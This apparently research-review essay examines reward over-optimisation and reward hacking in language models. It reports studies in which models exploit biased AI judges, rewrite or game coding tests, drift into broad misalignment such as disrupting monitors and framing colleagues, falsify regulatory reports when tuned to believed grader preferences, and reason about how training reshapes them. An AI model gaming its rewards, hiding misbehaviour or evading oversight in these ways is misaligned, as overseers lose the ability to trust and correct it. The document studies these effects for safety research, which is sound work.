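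Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of labels can support. They assume that rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that nobody knows the rewards when choosing which pairs to label. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average improvement can't exceed

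σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a new prompt. If p is 1 and K is large, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the limit only from 4.2 to 5.2 standard deviations.

Their proof also gives a reason to think that scarce labels alone don't explain the fall in true reward. They consider an ideal reward model, which scores each response at its average true reward given the labels. Under their assumptions, the expected proxy reward then equals the expected true reward for any policy, so optimising this model too hard wastes effort but doesn't lower true reward on average. The fall therefore comes from how real reward models extrapolate beyond their labels, and more labels help because they leave less to extrapolate.

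Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the human and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy scored about a million responses, or over 1,700 per label for the smallest dataset. The best true reward grew roughly with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxies, log M fitted almost as well, but M and its square root fitted much worse. The pattern also held when random errors reversed a third of the labels. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and an idealised version of reinforcement learning, so they don't show how a training run would behave.

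Other work has found over-optimisation outside Gao and colleagues' set-up. In course slides on RLHF, Lambert describes a recurring pattern in which the training reward keeps rising while other evaluations peak and then decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the over-optimisation formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model. A policy can therefore over-optimise just by fitting a fixed set of labels too closely, without millions of extra scores from a reward model.

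### AI judges and written rubrics

Developers can replace most human labels with an AI judge, a language model that scores responses against a written list of criteria called a rubric. People then supply information mainly as text. By the earlier estimate of 2,000 bits for a page of English, a one-page rubric contains less information than the summarisation labels did, but the judge has already learned what words like "accurate" and "polite" mean.

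Judges also have biases, such as favoring long or flattering answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted biases to see how quickly a model would exploit them (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks and health questions. One judge scored each response against the rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a particular feature. The researchers put the onset of hacking at the first step where the gap between the total score and the rubric score passed one threshold and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature passed another. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

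They suspected that onset depends on how closely the feature is associated with doing the task well. To measure this, they took responses from the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and divided the odds of finding the feature in a successful response by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful responses.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Onset |
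|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Praising its own answer | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Instructions | A particular format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Health | Praising its own answer | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Health | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | Step 68 |

Within each task, features with higher ratios led to earlier hacking. Two perfect orderings of three features would occur by chance once in 36 times, so the pattern is suggestive, but six runs of one small model can't establish it. The relationship is weaker across tasks, since particular words had a higher ratio in the instruction tasks than in the health tasks, yet the model exploited them later.

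Wang and colleagues' explanation is that rewards for good work also reinforce whatever tends to accompany it. A model that is learning to answer health questions well will produce more blessings if its good answers already contain them slightly more often than its bad ones. Accurate feedback about the intended task can therefore speed up one exploit and slow down another. Some of the differences may also come from how common each feature was at the start. Two of the eight combinations tested never led to hacking, and the researchers suggest that the rewarded features were too rare in those tasks.

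The model's abilities mattered after onset. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B used the rewarded format only 66% of the time, but it produced the other features 95–100% of the time. In training, the share of high-scoring responses that used that format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.

### Does the shortage hold back only the intended goal?

The argument from label scarcity is that human labels limit progress towards the intended goal, while nothing comparable limits progress towards an unintended one. The second part is too strong. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the bonus was available from the first step and didn't depend on human labels, yet hacking took between 68 and 478 steps to begin in some runs and never began in others. A model has to find and produce exploits of a judge, just as it does with a program-checked reward. Over-optimisation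 also needn't lead to a single unintended aim. The winning answers about tornadoes and potholes have little in common except that the proxy overrated them.

The first part leaves out pretraining, which gives both the reward model and the policy another source of information about human preferences. In Meta's tests, GPT-4 correctly predicted labellers' choices 58–59% of the time without any training on Meta's comparisons, while the company's own reward models were right 63–65% of the time. GPT-4's advantage over guessing was therefore more than half that of the specialised models. But a judge's biases may come from the same pretraining, and collecting more scores from the judge doesn't correct them.

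Small, careful datasets can also work well. Meta got notably better results when it set aside millions of third-party example answers and used fewer but better ones from its own contractors. It stopped collecting these answers at 27,540. InstructGPT followed instructions in languages that hardly appeared in its fine-tuning data, and labellers who had contributed nothing to its training preferred its answers about as often as those who had. These results are hard to explain if every part of the intended goal has to come from labels.

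A small number of examples can still carry a lot of information. If Meta's examples averaged 200 tokens, then at Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token they could carry about 16 million bits, over ten times the maximum for its 1.4 million comparisons at one bit each. Much of that information would concern wording, but it weakens the case that a few bits were enough. Meta also collected the comparisons after the examples, and its reward models were still improving as more comparisons arrived. The evaluations mostly measured whether people liked the answers, so they would not detect a model that had learned to please its labellers instead of serving its users.

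The strongest reply to the scarcity argument is that labelling can continue during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped prevent this kind of behaviour. Meta collected labels every week on responses from its latest models, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly as the policy changes.

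Fresh labels are more useful because they judge the model's current responses. Suppose an exploit appears in one response in 10,000 before training. About 13 of 64,832 random pairs of those responses would include it. If training then makes the exploit appear in half of all responses, about 50 of 100 new pairs would compare a response with the exploit to one without it.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If developers split a training run into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the final gold score becomes

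R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

By this formula, the policy can move k times as far before the true reward peaks, and the peak is k times as high. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions, and they expect the formula to fail when the stages become very short.

New labels can only correct mistakes that labellers notice. People can easily see that an agent in Pong never tries to score, but if they can't tell a flawed program from a working one, each new batch of labels will reinforce the flaw.

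## Whether learning an exploit amounts to acquiring a misaligned goal

When training rewards an unnoticed exploit, a model can learn it, sometimes within a few thousand attempts. The model could also learn a broader misaligned goal with few extra bits of information from the reward if pretraining has already linked the exploit to other kinds of misbehaviour.

Suppose an ideal learner is working out which kind of coding assistant to imitate. It gives 99% probability to an honest assistant, which rewrites tests once in 1,000 attempts, and 1% to a cheat, which rewrites them half the time. The cheat is 500 times as likely to rewrite a test, so a single rewritten test moves the odds by about 9 bits and raises the cheat's probability to 83%. If the cheat would also lie to users and disable monitoring, the learner now expects those behaviours too, although no example involved either.

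Now suppose the prompt says that rewriting tests is fine, so the honest assistant would also do it half the time. Both assistants are then equally likely to produce the same example, so the cheat's probability stays at 1%.

Gradient descent doesn't update on evidence this neatly, but the example leads to two predictions that researchers have tested. Rewarding an exploit should sometimes cause misbehaviour on unrelated tasks, and a prompt that permits the exploit should reduce this effect.

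### Misbehaviour far from the coding tasks

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks from the company's production environments. Models that learned to hack these tasks also behaved badly in unrelated evaluations.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) reproduced the set-up at the UK AI Security Institute and describe it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In the prompted version, the instructions told the model about the available exploits. In the document version, the researchers first trained the model on synthetic articles, papers and blog posts about the exploits, then ran reinforcement learning without mentioning them in the prompt. Anthropic found that training on the documents alone did not make its model more misaligned, which suggests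 that reinforcement learning caused the misalignment.

Anthropic then gave its models RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), this removed the misalignment from chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of it remained in some evaluations where the model carried out tasks as an agent. The result is consistent with the model having a stable goal that it learned to hide in conversation, but also with it having a collection of bad habits and losing only the ones that came up in chat.

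### The reproduction with open models

Golechha and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, along with the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, whose developers publish checkpoints from every stage of training. The models worked on competitive programming problems with the same three exploits that Beigi and colleagues used. Passing the tests counted four times as much as reasoning in the required format.

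In the prompted version, all four models learned to hack under most settings, even though the prompt asked them not to. In the document version, which used about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses on six evaluations adapted from Anthropic's, for the document-version runs in which the model learned to hack.

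| Model and run | Average of six evaluations | Betley and colleagues' questions | Alignment questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 12.8% | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 10.0% | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 6.3% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 5.7% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

In every row, the four evaluations shown account for the whole average, so the models must have scored about zero on the other two. In the first run, framing a colleague contributed 84% of the total. A goal that guides behaviour across situations should produce misbehaviour more evenly across the evaluations, although some evaluations may provoke it more easily.

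Golechha and colleagues also trained control models in the same way with the exploits disabled. Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned than its control. The difference was less certain for Olmo 7B, because its control had also drifted towards misalignment. The documents alone made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, contrary to Anthropic's result. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B did learn to hack, but its misalignment score fell.

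Differences in the models and the scoring may explain some of the gap between these results and Anthropic's. Golechha and colleagues used a stricter judge, which counted only clear signs of ill intent and ignored confused or garbled answers. They also fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, a standard way to produce broad misalignment, and its average score rose by only about 4 percentage points, so hacking may have had about as much effect as one could expect in this model. Still, hacking appeared consistently without consistent broad misalignment, so learning an exploit does not reliably produce a misaligned goal.

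### Broad effects of narrow training

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered this kind of spread, which they called emergent misalignment, before anyone linked it to reward hacking. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or called for the enslavement of humans. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way. In the original tests, models trained on the same insecure code also did not change if the training requests gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a class.

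Example answers carry information in every token, so this experiment does not show whether a sparse reward could have the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested this at OpenAI by training the reasoning model o3-mini with graders that rewarded incorrect answers in one narrow area at a time, such as car maintenance or legal advice. Training in many of these areas made the model broadly misaligned, although each attempt earned only a single score. The researchers conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

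A version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained version. The researchers saw no such difference when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on example answers, and they suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more when it learns from its own attempts.

However, these graders directly rewarded harmful advice rather than overlooking an exploit. Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. This finding and the mixed results from the open models suggest that the content of the rewarded behaviour affects how far it generalises.

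A very small change to a model can cause emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, produced it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a single rank-1 adapter trained on risky financial advice. Such an adapter changes the model's activations along only one direction at the point where it is applied. This leaves little room to encode detailed new aims, which suggests that the adapter amplifies something already in the model.

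The same study shows how fragile such results can be. After training on just 40 examples of safe advice, the misaligned model seemed to recover completely and even to resist becoming misaligned again. But Rao and colleagues found that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once they matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. They also found no consistent link between the model's behaviour and the abrupt changes in the adapter that earlier work had treated as a signature of emergent misalignment.

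### A character the model already has

The leading explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and narrow training makes one of them more prominent. Dubiński and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that illustrates this. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 harmless answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format, and when a later prompt used that format, the model often said it was Hitler and became misaligned on other subjects. Together, the answers identified a character with harmful aims, although no single answer revealed them.

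Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to be active for a recognisable kind of text. They compared the model before and after training on bad advice, and found a feature they called the "toxic persona" that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

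Picking out one of the 2.1 million features takes 21 bits, which an ideal learner could get from a few dozen informative rewards. Features are not equally likely candidates for a goal, and reinforcement learning doesn't search through them one by one, but if a ready-made character exists, selecting it could require similarly little information.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect, so the misaligned answers do not come from disturbing the model in general.

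The three most effective features in Gemma 2 9B each produced a different form of misalignment, from dreams of world domination to rigid views about gender, so the picture of a single villain is too simple. Most of the features that changed during fine-tuning had no apparent connection to alignment. Strengthening a feature shows that it can cause misaligned answers, but doesn't show that reinforcement learning would select it. A model that talks like a villain may also have no plan to act like one. The Gemma 3 model sometimes added that its cruel suggestions were hypothetical.

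Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model wrote from the same content did. Emergent misalignment may therefore require examples in which the assistant itself behaves badly, although the difference could also come from the style of model-written text.

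### When the prompt permits the exploit

Inoculation prompting tests the idea that training selects a character. During training, developers add an instruction that permits or requests the unwanted behaviour, then remove it when they use the model. If this idea is right, a model that hacks with permission is being obedient, so rewarding the hack should do less to promote a dishonest character.

In Anthropic's reinforcement learning runs, inoculation with a prompt that permitted hacking reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%, and the company has started using the method to train Claude. The models still learned to hack and still received reward for it. If the information in the rewards determined the goal, the permissive prompt should have made little difference.

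The prompt also supplies information, but that information does not pass through the reward. In the derivation from Thinking Machines, each update is a direction multiplied by an advantage. The prompt changes the direction, because it changes the context in which the attempt becomes more probable, but it does not change the reward's limit of one bit per episode. A single sentence of context can therefore affect what a model learns from thousands of rewards.

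Wichers and colleagues, in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), argue that the more strongly a prompt elicits the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it should suppress that behaviour afterwards, because it leaves less for training to change. Developers can therefore compare candidate prompts without a full training run.

Golechha and colleagues' reproduction gave a conflicting result. They trained Olmo 7B six times, with instructions ranging from a request to hack to a request not to. The model learned to hack in every run, soonest when asked to and latest when forbidden to. But the highest rates of monitor disruption and of framing a colleague occurred in runs with inoculation prompts.

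This experiment was small, the model had little misalignment to prevent, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model may have reduced misalignment further. It is weaker evidence than Anthropic's result, but it counts against assuming that inoculation works in general. It also shows that a prompt can make a model learn an exploit faster without changing the reward.

Inoculation may also hide misbehaviour without removing it. In a second 2025 paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained model behaved well when given no instruction or when asked to be helpful, honest and harmless, but telling it that it was evil easily brought back the misalignment. Telling it that it wrote secure code also did so to some degree.

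Dubiński and colleagues found this pattern after several kinds of training that seemed to prevent emergent misalignment. They asked the usual test questions with and without a cue that resembled the training data.

| Model and training | Cue | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with harmless chat | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
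| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Class materials | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The inoculated version of the Hitler experiment had a more extreme result. Most of the models almost never claimed to be Hitler without an instruction, but nearly always did when given the training instruction, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also led to the claim in a substantial share of answers.

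Training a model on its own answers led to less misalignment than training it on another model's. GPT-4.1 was trained to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When the researchers repeated that prompt with the usual test questions, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. In a related experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning behind the wrong answers cut misalignment from 6.3% to 3.1%. Anthropic's runs had both factors, which may help explain Anthropic's success. But Golechha and colleagues also trained models on their own attempts with reasoning, so neither factor explains why their result was different.

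### Acting on beliefs about the grader

Emergent misalignment shows that bad behaviour can spread, but not that the behaviour serves an aim. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research developed a test for reward-seeking that comes closer to showing this. They define reward-seeking as a causal effect of a model's beliefs about its grader on its behaviour. A model that aims at reward should change its methods when it comes to believe that the grader rewards something else.

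Changing a belief once would not be enough to show this. If a model reads that graders like list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, it might use more of them because it assumes users like them too, or just because it has been reading about them. That is why the researchers compare two copies of a model with opposite beliefs about what the grader and another authority, such as the user, prefer. The measure is

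grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader likes them − share when the user likes them

If the copies use comprehensions 80% and 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points. A general tendency to use comprehensions cancels out in the subtraction, and a model that sides with the user gets a negative score.

The researchers checked this measure on models they had deliberately trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified which of the three each model favoured. A version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned reward hacking only weakly changed much less than the strongly hacking version of gpt-oss-120b.

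This gap grew during o3's reinforcement learning, even though the researchers invented the grader's preferences after the training they were studying. That training could not have rewarded the model for following those preferences, so a collection of memorised exploits would not explain the result. At the late checkpoint, beliefs about the grader influenced both whether the model kept a promise and whether it falsified regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences.

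Reward-seeking and reward hacking can still each occur without the other. A model might skip every difficult test out of habit, without representing a grader, while a reward-seeker might behave perfectly because it expects good behaviour to be rewarded. The measure also can't show whether a model values reward for its own sake or pursues it to protect some other aim.

It is unclear how general the finding is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and found no such effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in many ways. Still, the result is evidence that reinforcement learning with checkable answers does not always produce reward-seeking.

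A model can also be wrong about what earns reward. OpenAI describes a model that could recognise a safety evaluation and still wrongly conclude that the evaluation rewarded following every instruction. A model that aims at reward could therefore behave badly even when its actual graders reward good behaviour.

### Knowing about the gap before exploiting it

Before a model can pursue reward instead of the task, it has to represent the difference between them. Beigi and colleagues found that their model could judge its code, predict the flawed tests and explain how to exploit them before it began to hack regularly. Their combined score measures how often the model shows all three abilities when questioned about a fixed set of hacks.

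The score predicted later hacking better than the current hacking rate did. Checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time but had high scores hacked an average of 37% of the time twenty steps later. Checkpoints that already hacked 15–30% of the time but had low scores reached only 25%.

The researchers also blocked two of the three exploits partway through training. After 60 more steps, the remaining exploit accounted for 85–91% of all hacks. This shift looks like a model pursuing reward by any available route, but the new rewards could also have reinforced the remaining exploit directly. Højmark and colleagues' test is more informative about goals because it changes what the model believes without rewarding the new behaviour.

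When Beigi and colleagues switched to accurate tests, hacking almost disappeared, but the score fell only from 0.74 to about 0.71. Random rewards reduced the score to roughly 0.15. Accurate feedback can therefore stop a model from using an exploit without making it forget how the exploit works. This knowledge is not a misaligned goal, since a model can also use it to write code that satisfies both the tests and the user.

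Across checkpoints, the score also explained 77% of the variation in how often the model gave misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' questions, which test for misalignment outside coding. Some correlation was likely because both rose during training. Beigi and colleagues note that the score rose about 45 steps before the misaligned answers did. But it also rose about 40 steps before sustained hacking, so hacking and broader misalignment must have increased at nearly the same time. The knowledge may have caused both, or the rewarded hacking may have caused the misalignment.

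The evidence on hacking itself is stronger. When the researchers removed the internal directions associated with the three abilities, the hacking rate fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy fell only from 61% to 59%. They did not report a similar test for misalignment outside coding.

### Reasoning about future training

A model might also consider how training will change it. In October 2026, Højmark and Newman reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally does this in ordinary evaluations that do not mention training. It sometimes reasoned that a bad action could be reinforced and become more likely in future models, and took this into account when deciding what to do.

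A schemer would need this kind of reasoning to protect a misaligned goal from training, but Højmark and Newman did not find scheming. In their examples, GLM-5.3 appeared to treat the goals it was protecting as ones its developers intended. Their best guess is that the reasoning grew out of reward-seeking and elaborate thinking about graders during reinforcement learning. Occasional examples in a finished model's transcripts don't show how often such reasoning arose in training or whether it changed what the model learned.

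### Stable goals or context-dependent habits?

Much of this evidence fits a sceptical reading, in which training creates habits that particular contexts bring out. When Betley and colleagues' model answered questions in a coding context, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65%. Wang and colleagues removed emergent misalignment with about 200 harmless examples, and Rao and colleagues' findings depended on the length of the answers. A coherent aim does not easily explain why an instruction *not* to adopt unexpected characters would make a model claim to be Hitler.

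Misbehaviour that depends on context can still be harmful and affect many subjects. Once a cue appeared, Dubiński and colleagues' models misbehaved on many subjects unrelated to their training. A stable goal can also produce different behaviour in different contexts. For example, an agent whose goal was to avoid correction would behave well whenever it expected someone to check. Golechha and colleagues found a possible hint of this in one misaligned model. Telling it that it was being evaluated reduced its misbehaviour more than asking it to behave well did. They tested only two models and are not confident in the effect.

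The features of the context that change a behaviour indicate whether it comes from a habit or a goal. A habit should vary with wording, format and resemblance to the training data, even when these have no bearing on any aim, whereas behaviour driven by a goal should change with information about what would achieve that goal. If a model disrupts monitoring in order to earn reward, convincing it that monitoring no longer affects its reward should stop the disruption, while reformatting the prompt should make little difference. The model should also find methods that training never rewarded, and give up something else to reach the same outcome.

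By this standard, the results for o3 are the best evidence of something like a goal, because o3's behaviour changed to match new beliefs about the grader across several kinds of task. Emergent misalignment is weaker evidence, because the cues that trigger the misaligned behaviour often have nothing to do with what that behaviour would achieve.

Researchers could apply both tests to checkpoints from a single run to see whether an exploit starts as a habit and later serves a goal. They would also need to know what causes the change. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Applying it to reward-seeking could help show whether reward-seeking spreads because it earns more reward or because training reinforces something that accompanies it.

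## What happens when the amount of feedback per episode is changed

If scarce feedback limits how fast a model learns, the model should learn faster when each episode gives it more information and slower when it gives less. Researchers have tested both, with feedback ranging from rewards that contain no information to a score on every token. Most of these experiments also changed something else, which makes their results harder to interpret.

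Developers can add bits to each episode by reporting the share of tests passed instead of only pass or fail. Running more episodes also supplies more bits, but gives the model more chances to find a new behaviour by chance. Repairing a test that fake solutions can pass makes the feedback more accurate without adding bits. The repair should slow the learning of an exploit, while a more detailed report from the faulty tests could speed it up.

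### Rewards that contain no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with a series of increasingly bad rewards. The random reward was 1 for about half of all answers, chosen by chance, so each reward had one bit of entropy but carried no information about the answer. Another reward was given only to answers that matched a wrong label, so it carried information about that label rather than the correct answer.

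| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, from 49.4% |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Chance | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to a habit the model already had. In 65% of its answers, it reasoned by writing Python code that it could not run. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. After training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to 95.6%. Making the model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training. Llama and OLMo2 models had no such useful habit, and random or wrong rewards mostly left their performance unchanged or made it worse.

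Under the other rewards in the table, code appeared in around 90% of answers within 15 steps, while under random rewards it spread more gradually. When the researchers directly rewarded the word "python", more than 99% of answers contained code after 20 steps. Information about a behaviour therefore speeds up its growth, but these results compare some information with none, and do not show that four bits would work faster than one.

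It is less clear why random rewards push a model in any consistent direction. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, GRPO's cap on how far one update can shift a token's probability. The cap is proportional to the token's current probability. With a cap of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. This could favour whatever the model already does often.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved without it. They propose that stronger models benefit more because random rewards go to fewer wrong answers. But under their formula, random rewards give correct answers no net reinforcement on average, whatever the pass rate. The formula can explain why accuracy fluctuates less in models that are usually right, but not why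 any model improves on average.

Other critics doubt that the gains reflect better reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes a test that gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The Qwen model's pretraining data probably included many of the problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that on newly generated calculations, only correct rewards gave the same Qwen model steady gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues, by comparing them with official or standardised results. Shao and colleagues themselves found that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt could raise the untrained model's score considerably.

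Memorised problems can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used synthetic arithmetic problems to train checkpoints of OLMo-2, a model with seven billion parameters. Starting from the checkpoint at the end of the main phase of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from 2.5%, and random rewards raised it by an average of 4.3 points. After the model was pretrained on another 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points.

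The eight runs behind that average varied widely. Four reached 59–77.5% and accounted for most of the gain. Across twelve checkpoints from this later phase, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and exceeded 10 points at only three.

Mao and colleagues also trained the two neighbouring checkpoints on exactly the same answers and random rewards. On answers written by the later checkpoint, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. On answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 and the earlier one gained 0.6. Since both checkpoints received the same information from the rewards and trained on the same answers, the difference in their gains must come from the starting model.

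This supports the view that most of what reinforcement learning brings out comes from pretraining. It also means that a model's behaviour can change even when the rewards are uninformative, and in principle such rewards could amplify an unwanted habit as well as a useful one. But the direction of the change varied so much between runs that random rewards seem an unreliable way to produce any particular goal.

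### Feedback on every step or token

At the other extreme, developers can give much more feedback on each attempt. A process reward scores each step of the reasoning. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model scores every token written by the model being trained. Written feedback describes what went wrong. The table gives rough figures for a 1,000-token answer.

| Feedback | Assumption | Bits it could carry |
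|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | Pass or fail | 1 |
| Process reward | 20 steps, each right or wrong | 20 |
| Written critique | 100 tokens at Ord's 3 bits each | 300 |
| Teacher's scores | One bit per token | 1,000 |

In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, the student writes an answer, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token at that point. The token's advantage is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's, so training discourages tokens to which the teacher gives a lower probability than the student does. In one example, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher penalised the phrases that began this line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them.

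To measure the benefit, Thinking Machines Lab first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics by reinforcement learning, which took 70 steps. It then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original, which matched the teacher in fewer than 10 steps. The lab estimates that distillation needed 7–10 times fewer steps and 50–100 times less computation. The reduction in computation was larger because distillation also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches.

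The experiment shows that a model can learn the results of reinforcement learning much faster than reinforcement learning produced them. But as in Zhu and colleagues' distillation experiment, the teacher had already learned the task, so the speed-up doesn't show that low bandwidth made the original training slow. Thinking Machines Lab itself suggests that reinforcement learning spends most of its computation on searching for strategies, which the comparison leaves out. The reduction in steps was also far smaller than the increase in the number of scores.

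Distillation would presumably pass on an unintended goal just as efficiently. If the teacher had learned to rewrite tests, its token scores would favour doing so, and the student could pick up the habit without having to discover it.

Written feedback has produced a smaller speed-up. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026) trained a small Gemini model to write instructions for a larger model whose weights stayed fixed. The small model received ordinary numerical rewards, and its prompt contained earlier instructions with written critiques of the results. The critiques made training converge up to 2.4 times faster but improved final performance only modestly. Because the critic compared each answer with the correct one and the critiques were in the prompt, the small model got better information and a better starting point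 for each attempt, as well as more bits of feedback.

### Hacking with denser feedback

Thinking Machines Lab calls the teacher's signal "unhackable", in the sense that a student who scores well must be doing what the teacher considers likely. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where this offered little protection. When Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 99.4% of the student's final answers hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher's own answers hit the limit 2.1% of the time and were never severely repetitive.

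Before training, the teacher already scored the student's overlong, repetitive answers higher than its better ones, probably because a phrase that has appeared several times is easy to predict, even for a model that would never have started repeating it. Training then made the highly scored answers more common. When Cui and colleagues excluded answers that reached the length limit, the collapse was less severe and average accuracy rose by 3.08 points.

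A signal on every token can therefore be wrong. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) describes wrong answers that earn a positive total from the teacher because they contain familiar patterns, and correct answers that earn a negative total because they are unusual. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) notes that the teacher can make a token less likely while the outcome reward makes it more likely. In these cases, a pass/fail check of the answer is a better training signal, even though it carries far fewer bits.

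The most direct comparison of reward densities is *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a solo student project by Gernitis for a Stanford course in 2026. Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics with outcome rewards, process rewards or a teacher's token scores, and tried each reward with five adapter sizes and with full fine-tuning. Each combination was run three times, for a total of 54 runs. The smallest adapter, at rank 1, matched full fine-tuning with all three rewards, although denser rewards should need larger adapters if they put more information into a model.

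| Reward | Accuracy, from 37.5% |
|---|---|
| Outcome, one score per answer | 52% at the end |
| Process, one score per step | 48% at its peak, then 0% |
| Teacher, one score per token | 43% at the end |

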